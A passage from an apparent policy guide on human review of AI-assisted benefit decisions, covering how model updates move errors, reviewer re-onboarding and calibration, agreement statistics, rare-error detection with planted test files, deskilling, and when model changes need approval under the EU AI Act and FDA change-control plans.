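Whether the final decisions improve depends on the reviewers. With the old model, they caught 80% of the 200 errors and missed 40. After the update, they still catch 80% of the 90 errors that both versions make, and miss 18. But suppose they catch only 20% of the 60 new errors because they are not looking for them, and miss 48. They would then miss 66 errors, up from 40, even though the model makes 50 fewer.

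To let no more errors reach claimants than before, reviewers would have to catch at least 38 of the 60 new errors, or 63%. The update removed 110 errors, but reviewers were already catching 88 of them, so only 22 had been reaching claimants. The update therefore helps only if reviewers miss fewer than 22 of the new errors. When reviewers know the old model well, an update gains less by fixing its familiar faults and can lose more by introducing new ones.

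Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers sorted objects as defective or not with an AI partner called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Because the correct labels were random, players could not learn to do the task themselves and could only learn when to trust Marvin, for example by noticing that it always failed on blue squares.

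Halfway through 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. In one group, it made the same type of error less often. In another, it failed only on some of the objects where it had failed before, such as small blue squares. Neither update caused new errors, and such compatible updates improved the players' results. In a third group, the errors moved to objects on which Marvin had been reliable. Until these players relearned when to trust Marvin, they did worse than if the experimenters had kept the old, less accurate version.

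The payments show how large the loss can be. A player who knows exactly when the original Marvin fails earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 objects. If every error then moves and the player does not notice, the player still has the answer computed for the 20 objects that used to be risky and accepts the recommendation for the other 80, of which 15 are now wrong. That player earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. A player who learns the new pattern perfectly can earn 340 cents.

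These players found out immediately whether each decision was right. A benefit reviewer may not learn of a mistake until an appeal months later, or may never learn of it, so relearning at work is likely to take longer than in the game.

Ordinary retraining does little to keep a model correct on cases it previously got right. In the same paper, Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. Performance rose in all three tasks, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. This was an unusually large increase in data, and smaller updates may cause fewer new errors. Developers can penalise new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues did this and improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance. An agency that buys its model can't change the training, but it can ask the supplier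 for the compatibility score.

The score does not show what kinds of errors the model makes. If all 60 new errors involve blurred rent agreements, reviewers can learn about them in a morning. If the errors have nothing in common, there is no rule to teach, and the agency has to add more checking or keep the old version.

### What newer models show

Recent language models still get some questions wrong that their predecessors got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to fairly small, openly available models, using questions in science, mathematics and programming. In one case, the older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the newer one named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu report the "negative flip rate", which is one minus the compatibility score. In the agency's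 example, that rate is 7.5%.

Researchers tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after a model update. Some of the new errors were in cases that had not been hard for the old model, and no single measure, including the new model's confidence, predicted the errors best in every kind of task. The agency therefore can't rely on the new model's risk score to send the new errors to a reviewer.

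Updates to commercial models have the same effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how well documents match a search. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly, giving a compatibility score of 0.943. One wording of the instructions also caused far more broken answers than another for nearly all the model families. An organisation therefore has to calculate the score with its own instructions and cases.

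Going back to the old version can be even more disruptive. In the agency's example, the new model is right on 850 claims and the old one on 740 of those, so the compatibility score for a return is 740/850, or about 0.87. Reviewers who have adapted to the new model would face 110 errors that the new model did not make. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution* reports the same pattern in real models after successful upgrades. If an agency reverses an update after two months, its reviewers need re-onboarding, even though they used to know the old model.

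These studies confirm that updates change which cases a model gets wrong, but they did not involve human reviewers. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Marvin study with professionals. The nearest evidence comes from a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, in which the quality of an AI's advice dropped sharply after 20 of 30 decisions. Players made good final choices 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not worsen as much, so the advice was responsible. The AI went from mostly right to mostly wrong, a far more drastic change than an ordinary update, yet most players still did not adapt within ten decisions.

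People may also be slow to revise their opinion of a model. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for 30 tasks each. After each task, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change. Biswas and colleagues warn that some participants may have changed their minds slightly without moving the number, or may have rounded. Even so, an agency would be taking a risk by leaving reviewers to learn about a new model from experience.

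### What re-onboarding should contain

Reviewers who qualified on the old model already know the law and the files, so retraining after an update can be short and cover only what has changed. The agency needs to decide which updates are large enough to require retraining. For those updates, the evidence supports four steps.

Reviewers should hear about the update before they see its first recommendation. The notice should list which errors have become rarer, which are new and what reviewers should do differently. At the agency, it might state that the new version handles back payments well but misreads blurred rent agreements, so reviewers should open the original document. A message that only announces an improved version could do harm by leading reviewers to trust the model more in all cases.

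**Examples of new errors.** Telling reviewers that a model has been updated may not be enough. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people gave feedback to a program that collected coloured balls on a grid, and were then told that it had been updated. Some received only a text message. Others watched the old and new versions side by side, in the same situation as before, in a random one, or in the one where the two versions' results differed most. The last group was significantly better at recognising whether an update had helped or harmed. Seeing that situation also counteracted people's tendency to assume that their feedback had improved the program. Benefit reviewers might be less inclined to assume this, since they don't usually shape the update.

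The agency can find such examples by running both versions on the same recent claims. If the only outputs are grant and refuse, the versions produce different outputs on exactly the claims where one is right and the other is wrong. The earlier example has 170 of these claims, 60 with new errors and 110 with corrected ones. At an hour per file, staff can find all the new errors in 170 hours instead of reading all 1,000 files, although they won't find the 90 errors that both versions make. They then group the 60 new errors, choose a few from each group and teach these to reviewers with the same steps as in onboarding. Reviewers also need the overall error rates, because examples chosen where the versions differ make the change look bigger than it is.

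*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. The agency can use one as a short retest after the update, with files that contain the new errors. It should also include some back payments that the new model reads correctly, because reviewers who spent two years correcting the old model's misreadings of them may keep making the same change out of habit. Adding a few ordinary claims makes the test less predictable.

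Ten files are too few to rate one reviewer precisely, but the combined results of all twenty reviewers give a useful estimate of the share of new errors they catch. If the group catches only a third of the misread rent agreements, the agency should improve the lesson and delay the switch to the new model.

In the first weeks after an update, a colleague should recheck a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted, particularly in the groups of claims that the update affected. A retest isn't enough because it covers only errors that staff have already found, and people may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. If 100 files in the sample contain no missed errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the rate of missed errors, and the agency can return to its regular checks. If the colleague finds missed errors, the agency can use them as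 the next examples for reviewers. Reviewers also need fewer files per day during this period because they have to read slowly again.

No trial has tested these four steps together. Side-by-side examples have direct experimental support, though from a simple game, while the retest and the closer checking rest mainly on the reasoning above. Half a day of training for all twenty reviewers costs about $2,400, at $5 for ten minutes of each reviewer's time. In the worked example, reviewers who catch 80% of the new errors miss 30 errors per 1,000 claims in total, compared with 66 if they catch only 20% of the new ones. At $200 an error, the difference is $7,200 per 1,000 claims, so the training would pay for itself after about 330 such claims. That holds only if the training restores the 80% catch rate, which is another reason to keep the retest.

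Reviewers who return from a long absence need the same steps, but the comparison must start from the version they last used, because small updates can add up. If each of three updates has a compatibility score of 0.97 and breaks different cases, a reviewer who missed all three returns to a model that fails on about 9% of the cases it used to get right. The agency may have judged each update too small for retraining, but the returning reviewer faces all the new errors at once, without the time colleagues had to adjust to each update before the next.

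## How do you keep reviewers consistent and alert?

Reviewers who have finished onboarding can still go wrong in three ways. They may disagree with each other, so that a claimant's result depends on who opens the file. Their standards may shift together, so that they still agree with each other but decide cases differently than they did last year. Or they may overlook the model's errors because errors have become rare.

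No single check finds all of these problems. If two reviewers decide the same file separately, the agency can see whether they disagree, but their answers will match if both have become stricter since January. Having them decide last year's files again would reveal that change. However, few of those files contain an error, so they show little about how often reviewers miss one. To measure that, the agency needs files in which it already knows that the model is wrong.

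### Running a calibration round

Before the round, experienced staff at the benefit agency choose ten closed claims and agree on a reference answer for each. Each of the twenty reviewers then decides all ten claims alone and writes down their reasons. If they talked first, the others might follow the most confident person, and the agency would not find out who had misunderstood the rule.

Staff compare the reviewers' answers with the reference answers and with each other. If one reviewer differs from the other nineteen, that person probably needs help. If eleven accept a landlord's text message as proof of a tenancy and nine don't, the instructions are probably unclear. If nineteen reject the reference answer, staff should first check whether it is wrong. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, describes a programme that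 re-examines a reference case when fewer than 60% of raters give it the agreed score. An expert removes the case if the agreed score was wrong. A case that is too close to the border between two scores to test anyone fairly can become a teaching example.

The reviewers then discuss the files on which they disagreed, and someone writes down a specific rule that settles the point. For example, the rule might accept a text message if it gives the address and the rent, and the claimant's bank statement shows a matching payment. An instruction like "Use judgement with informal evidence" would not resolve the disagreement. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* recommends explicit wording, and cites a case in which a fairly simple change to the scoring instructions greatly improved the quality of the scores. Staff can try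 the new rule on two or three fresh files and revise it if the reviewers still disagree.

The agency also has to decide, before anyone sees the results, what will happen to reviewers who do badly. Under the ETS guide, a rater who falls below the required standard gets retraining or stops scoring, permanently or until they pass a new test. Staff may also check a sample of that rater's earlier scores and replace them. The ICO likewise expects organisations to have a way of reopening decisions "if there is one rogue human reviewer".

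A test of ten files is too short to justify suspending a reviewer. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, asked 45 raters to score 75 essays from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American test for applicants to graduate school, and then 100 more. Raters who did well on the first set tended to do well on the second. A test of ten essays gave the same pass or fail result as the full 75 in 87% of cases. At that rate, a ten-file round would give the wrong result for two or three of the agency's twenty reviewers, so the agency should use it to decide who takes a longer test.

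### What an agreement figure leaves out

Between rounds, the agency can ask a second reviewer to decide a random sample of real claims, say 200, without seeing the first reviewer's answers.

| | Second reviewer upholds | Second reviewer overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer upholds | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| First reviewer overturns | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. But both uphold most recommendations, so they would often agree even if each picked claims to overturn at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

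κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Each reviewer upholds 82.5% of recommendations and overturns 17.5%, so we would expect them to agree on 71.1% by chance (0.825 × 0.825 + 0.175 × 0.175). They actually agree on 85%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.48, which means their agreement is slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

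The table shows that when one reviewer overturned a recommendation, the other upheld it 43% of the time. The outcome for a claimant whose refusal looks doubtful therefore depends heavily on who reviews it, which the 85% agreement figure obscures.

Kappa can also mislead because it depends on the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn. If both reviewers had upheld 85 claims and overturned 85, with the same 30 disagreements, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. A better model that leaves fewer recommendations to overturn can therefore lower kappa even if the reviewers are just as consistent. Before comparing kappa between years, staff should check that the share of overturned recommendations is similar, and keep the full table.

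Neither figure measures accuracy. Suppose auditors find that 12 of the 150 recommendations both reviewers upheld were wrong. The reviewers agreed on all 12, so those errors raised the agreement rate. If two reviewers accepted everything the model recommended, they would agree 100% of the time. For this reason, ETS warns that agreement cannot confirm that raters are applying the scoring rules as intended.

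Adding more reviewers doesn't always help either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous "blast" cells among pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person has a probability *p* of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

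*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. If each reviewer misses 60% of misread rent agreements, a vote of three will miss about 65% and a vote of seven about 71%. The agency has to teach reviewers to recognise the error before a second opinion is of any use.

### How long does a calibration last?

The most direct evidence again comes from essay scoring. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (2019), Wendler, Glazer and Cline had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. Raters calibrated by taking a test on essays with agreed scores. The effect of first-day calibration lasted through at least three scoring days, and the researchers concluded that daily calibration may not be necessary.

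This doesn't settle whether an agency should calibrate monthly or yearly. The effect lasted at least three days, but it might have disappeared in the second week or continued for months. The raters were experienced, and the mix of scores in the study may not have matched what they see at work. Accuracy may also have depended on the type of essay. For benefit reviewers, the law and the model can also change while they work, and no earlier calibration could prepare them for that.

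Long breaks do seem to reduce accuracy. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that GRE raters were less accurate in live scoring the more days had passed since they last scored. This supports checking reviewers after an absence, but for those who work every day, practice may either preserve the standard or reinforce a personal interpretation of it that nobody has corrected.

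The agency could test whether monthly rounds work better than quarterly ones by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to each and comparing their accuracy on the same test files at the end of each quarter. As in the onboarding trial, groups of ten would show only large differences, so in the meantime the agency can compare the cost of a round with the cost of the errors it would need to prevent. At ten minutes a file and an hour of discussion, a round takes twenty reviewers about 53 hours and costs $1,600. If each error costs $200, a monthly round pays for itself when it prevents eight errors a month.

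### When all reviewers drift together

The agency can detect drift using the old files that it mixes into each year's work when it checks its categories. One programme in the ETS guide does this every year with 2,000 answers from the previous three years. It groups the answers by their original score, from 1 to 5, and investigates if any group's new average has moved by more than a quarter of a point.

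But the way staff choose the old cases can make reviewers seem to have drifted when they haven't, as *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows. Suppose the agency wants plenty of overturned recommendations to study, so it picks 100 old claims where reviewers overturned the model's recommendation and 100 where they upheld it. Standards have not changed, and reviewers disagree exactly as often as in the table above. They will overturn the recommendation in about 57 of the first hundred claims and 9 of the second. The total number overturned falls from 100 to 66, and a manager might conclude that reviewers had become a third less willing to overrule the model.

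The fall comes from how the claims were selected. Some of the 100 overturned claims were borderline and happened to reach a reviewer who overturned them. Another reviewer would uphold many of these. Borderline claims in the upheld group can change too, but they make up a much smaller share of that group.

Staff should compare the current rate of disagreement with the rate at which reviewers already disagreed when the claims were first decided. If a second reviewer at the time would have upheld 43 of the 100 overturned claims and today's reviewers uphold 44, nothing has changed. If today's reviewers uphold 60, they have probably become more reluctant to overrule the model. Staff should do this separately for upheld and overturned claims, then combine the results.

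Donoghue and Sgammato tested both methods in simulations covering 78,750 combinations of conditions. The usual comparison raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each original score. It worked properly only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original cases. Their alternative kept false alarms to about 2% on average, regardless of how staff chose the sample, and detected most real changes, though less reliably with only 50 cases. The agency can use it next year only if it collects second opinions on a sample of claims this year.

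The old claims must also be ones whose rules haven't changed. Even then, a difference shows only that reviewers have changed. They may have become careless or corrected a mistake that everyone made last year, and someone has to read the files to find out which.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are more likely to overlook something when it seldom appears. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues ran the first experiment on this effect in visual search, and people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) give two likely reasons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*: people who rarely find a target want more evidence before they report one, and they stop looking sooner. Radiologists and airport security officers show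 similar patterns to beginners, so experience offers little protection.

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers could catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 reviewed claims, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors and miss 20. A new model is wrong on only 20, but reviewers now catch 60% and miss 8. Claimants are better off, but the same $5,000 of review catches 12 errors instead of 80, and a manager who still assumes an 80% catch rate will think only 4 errors got through. A review threshold reduces this problem if the scores are accurate, because it removes safe claims from the queue when the model improves.

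When a target becomes rare, people can become more or less cautious about reporting it, depending on whether they get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed online participants dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. The share of blue dots then fell from half to a tenth without any announcement. Participants began to call fewer ambiguous dots blue when they learned after each answer whether they were right, and more when they received no feedback.

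Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now dots they wrongly called blue, so they say it less. Benefit reviewers may experience both pressures. Finding one misread payslip in a long file is like a search, while deciding whether a vague letter proves a tenancy is more like judging a purplish dot. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might skim the payslips and start overturning recommendations over trivial flaws in letters.

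Reviewers would be less able to notice the model's errors if the agency responded to the dot experiment by no longer telling them whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, which in one group was wrong about each of the first four. When participants in that group saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant persuaded them 21% of the time on the last question. When they did not see the answers, it persuaded them 48% of the time, more often than an assistant that had always been right (38%). If a benefit model is wrong about only one kind of rent agreement, the error would be harder to detect, so reviewers are unlikely to notice it unaided.

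Reviewers need feedback, but if almost all of it covers cases where the system's recommendation was correct, they may learn to expect no errors. The agency can include more cases where the recommendation was wrong.

### An experiment with the mix of feedback

Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people who looked for blast cells on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were test images with known answers, mixed in with unlabelled ones. After each test image, participants saw the correct answer, and their results on the test images determined the prizes. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts, and participants never learned whether their answers on unlabelled images were right.

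The researchers divided the app's users randomly into four groups. Blasts appeared in 20% of the test images for two groups, the same share as among the unlabelled images, and in 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no to whether the cell was a blast, and the other used a slider to give the probability that it was.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more cells, whichever way they answered. All groups judged the same unlabelled images, so the change in feedback had altered their judgements.

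When the researchers combined nine people's answers for each image, the answer format affected how many blasts were missed. With blasts making up 20% of the feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while averaged probabilities missed far fewer. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance of a blast has to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but if they give a probability, the 45% counts towards the average.

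The researchers also corrected the probabilities, using the test images to learn how far people's estimates were from the truth. If *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one, then

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β.

The number β moves all estimates up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, the odds roughly triple and an estimate of 30% becomes 56%. In the group whose feedback included few blasts, correcting each person's answers separately made the results worse, and individuals then missed nearly 60% of blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest this happened because each person had seen too few test images for a stable correction. When they averaged the nine corrected answers and then corrected the average, the combined labels missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other cells.

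The yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts, and a model trained on them missed 24%. An agency that retrains its model on reviewers' decisions may likewise teach it to repeat the errors that reviewers overlook.

These results come from quick judgments about pictures by people who chose to enter a contest. A benefit reviewer spends longer on each file and usually decides alone, so the agency can't count on nine opinions to cancel out individual mistakes. It could still ask reviewers for a probability as well as a decision, and send the most doubtful claims to a colleague.

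Including more errors in the feedback could also harm claimants. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the new mix cuts the share of errors that reviewers miss from 40% to 20%, they catch 10 more. But if they also overturn 3% of the 950 correct recommendations instead of 1%, they create 19 more errors. Staff have to measure both effects. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping one set of test cases with the same mix as real work, for measuring performance, and another with a mix chosen for training.

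### Planting errors in the queue

An agency can plant both kinds of test case in the ordinary queue, as files with known answers that look to the reviewer like any others. ETS describes two programmes in which such cases made up about 5% and 10% of the answers. If an agency planted 50 files with wrong recommendations among 1,000 real claims and reviewers caught 40 of them, it would know its catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. Some of the planted files should have correct recommendations, as in the qualifying test.

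Planted cases can also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 25 of 250 displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, they found more of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms remained rare, at under 2.2%. Putting 50 extra displays in one block halfway through, half of them with a T, worked about as well. With either method, students took an average of 3.0 seconds to answer that there was no T, instead of 2.8.

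In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and planting letters mainly helped them find the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at shapes resembling that letter but didn't examine more of each display. If the agency plants only misread back payments, its reviewers may get better at finding those but not misread rent agreements. The planted errors have to come from recent audits and cover every important type.

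Planting as many cases as Becker and colleagues did would be expensive. One planted file for every five real ones adds 200 files per 1,000 claims, at a cost of $1,000. If the planted files raise the catch rate from 60% to 80%, reviewers catch 6 more errors, worth $1,200, when 30 of the real recommendations are wrong, and 20 more, worth $4,000, when 100 are wrong. Planted cases are least worthwhile where errors are rarest, even though reviewers need them most there. An agency with few errors might do better to plant a small number for measurement and concentrate on practice between shifts.

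One option in the ICO's toolkit is "mystery shopping", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". For example, when a reviewer overturns a refusal, the system might show a false argument that the refusal was right. This tests whether reviewers stand by a sound decision under pressure, whereas an ordinary planted case tests whether they notice the error. An agency might need both tests, since a reviewer who notices errors may still give way when challenged.

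If the exercise used a live claim and the reviewer believed the false information, a claimant could lose money because of a test. Staff should use closed or invented claims, block any payment or letter, and tell the reviewer the truth straight afterwards. They must also keep planted files out of the override figures and the model's retraining data, or the agency will count made-up errors as real ones and train the model on them.

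Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted test files by an old date or an odd reference number. The measured catch rate then rises while real errors still get through, which can only be noticed by auditing a random sample of accepted recommendations. Other reviewers may start to suspect a trap in every file and overturn good recommendations to be safe. Telling reviewers in advance that the queue contains test files, and responding to a first failure with training rather than discipline, should reduce this suspicion.

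### What airport screeners have to do

Airport security routinely uses planted cases. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues report that many countries require TIP, and that US screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

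The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out how often screeners must train. The version that Britain has kept in its own law contains these requirements for people who operate X-ray equipment:

| Requirement | Amount or interval |
|---|---|
| Image recognition training and testing, in a classroom or on a computer | at least 6 hours in every 6 months |
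| Alternative: TIP training at work | at least 6,000 images of 1,500 threat articles, and at least a third of working hours on the equipment |
| Evaluation of each screener's performance | every 6 months |
| Recertification, with a standard image test and an evaluation of performance at work | at least every 3 years |

A screener who does not recertify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses the right to do the job. Few organisations that review automated decisions have a comparable rule. If the benefit agency adopted the six-hour requirement, twenty reviewers would train for a total of 240 hours a year. This would cost $7,200, which the agency would recover by preventing 36 errors.

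The regulation's choice of training material may be more useful to copy than its number of hours. For classroom training, it allows a set of the projected images that screeners miss most often and pictures of recently captured threats, as long as no screener trains with the same image twice in three years. The agency could build its own set from the errors that reviewers miss most often and new errors that auditors find.

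The comparison has limits. A projected gun is definitely there, and the screener learns this within seconds. But experienced reviewers may disagree about a tenancy, so the agency has to settle the reference answer before it can test anyone. Guns also look much the same from year to year, while a change in benefit law can make a planted file's answer wrong, so someone has to recheck the collection whenever the law changes.

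### Losing the skill of deciding alone

Reviewers who always start from a recommendation may get worse at deciding without one. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. They compared only examinations in which the doctors worked without the software. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

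Critics doubted that the software had caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the centres introduced it, so the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The two groups of patients may also have differed, since nobody had assigned doctors at random to work with or without the software. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

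Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Someone used to a warning signal might look less carefully on a day without it, but recover quickly once the signal is gone for good. Lost skill would take practice to restore. The Polish figures don't show which happened, and they come from a task where the doctor has seconds to notice a growth on a moving image, so they are weak evidence about people who read benefit files.

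The agency can test its own reviewers by giving them a few files each month without the model's recommendation. Reviewers also decided old claims without it during onboarding, so the agency can compare the two sets of results if the files are about equally difficult. If reviewers still decide the monthly files well but catch fewer of the model's errors, they have kept the skill but are relying too much on the recommendation. In that case, planted cases with feedback are the better remedy. If their unaided decisions have also become worse, they need regular practice without the model.

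## Which model changes need approval?

A change needs approval before use if it could noticeably alter decisions about people, or if it applies the model to people or purposes nobody has tested it for. The amount of technical work involved is a poor guide to whether a change needs approval, since adding one word to an instruction can reverse hundreds of decisions and moving the whole system to new servers may not reverse any.

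### What can change

Suppose the benefit agency uses a supplier's language model to read claimants' letters and payslips, and its own statistical model to recommend a decision. Many parts of this arrangement can change.

| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | staff retrain the statistical model | errors move to other kinds of claim |
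| Training data | staff drop claims more than three years old | the model handles rare cases worse |
| Input features, the facts a model uses | staff add the claimant's postcode | results differ between neighbourhoods |
| Prompt, the written instructions for a language model | "usual income" becomes "latest income" | people with irregular pay get different results |
| Retrieved documents, which the system looks up for each case | a new benefits handbook replaces the old one | the system applies different rules |
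| Review threshold | 3% becomes 5% | 600 fewer claims a month reach a reviewer |
| Supplier's model version | the supplier releases a successor | the model misreads different documents |
| Population served | students become eligible | the model assesses incomes unlike those it learned from |
| Purpose | staff use the error scores to select people for fraud checks | a high score leads to an investigation |

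Suppose 1,200 of the 10,000 monthly claims come from people with irregular pay. If the one-word prompt edit moves a fifth of them across an income limit, it changes 240 decisions a month. Some people lose money after a good month and others gain it after a bad one, so the overall share of claims granted may hardly change, and a manager who watches only that share would miss the effect.

Moving a model to new servers can take engineers months. The new servers may round some scores differently in the sixth decimal place, but if no score is that close to a limit, every claimant gets the same result.

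Changes outside the software matter too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, distinguishes between changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight arrangements. If the agency cuts the review time for each file from ten minutes to five, reviewers will probably miss more errors even though the software is the same.

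Staff should test a change on whole claims, not only on the part they altered. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews evidence on AI systems that write software and finds that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, and that improving one part often fails to improve the final result. Benefit systems may behave differently, but their parts depend on each other in the same way.

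### The AI Act: changes that the provider did not plan

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. That assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy and human oversight. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed.

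A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. CERRE notes that EU product guidance, on which the Act builds, lets companies reuse tests for anything the change did not affect.

For most decision systems, model changes don't need an outsider's approval. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for hiring, credit or public benefits do the assessment themselves. The EU amended this article in 2026, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording, so providers need to check the final text.

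The Act isn't entirely clear about how much effect a change must have to count as a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, includes any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example, but the definition itself requires that compliance "is affected". A provider that changes the operating system could argue that it has made no substantial modification if the decisions stay identical, but it has to test the system to find out whether they do.

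CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to assess employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties, including the new assessment.

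Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify. The retailer might use it for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cutoff on the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. CERRE leaves these hypothetical cases open because the answer depends partly on what the provider wrote in the initial assessment. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

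A provider can reduce its later work by planning for many changes at the start, which is useful if the plan is specific. But a provider could use a sentence such as "we will update the model when necessary" to justify almost any change. Where providers assess themselves, no outsider has to read the plan before the system goes on sale.

### Medical AI in the United States: approval of a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads the plan itself. A maker of medical AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out the changes in it without a new application for each one. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain three things:

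- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

A hypothetical company might sell software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays and want to retrain it twice a year. Its description would say that the company will add X-rays from more hospitals but keep the same type of input and output. Its methods would specify where the new images come from, how the company keeps test images out of the training data and what result a new version must achieve, for example finding at least 90% of pneumonia cases and doing no worse than before in any age group. The impact assessment would discuss what could go wrong, such as lower accuracy on images from older machines, and how the tests would reveal it.

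If the next version finds only 88% of cases, the company can't release it under the plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that a maker needs a new submission if a change is not in the plan, or doesn't follow its methods or meet its acceptance criteria. The plan should describe specific, limited changes that the maker can verify. Ballard Spahr adds that the changes must keep the product within its intended use, so the company could not use its plan to add tumour detection.

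The guidance is not binding, though it is based on a statute. Its approach suits changes that a maker can predict and test the same way each time. It is less useful for a language model bought from another company, because the buyer can't describe the next version before the supplier builds it.

### EU banks: sorting changes partly by numbers

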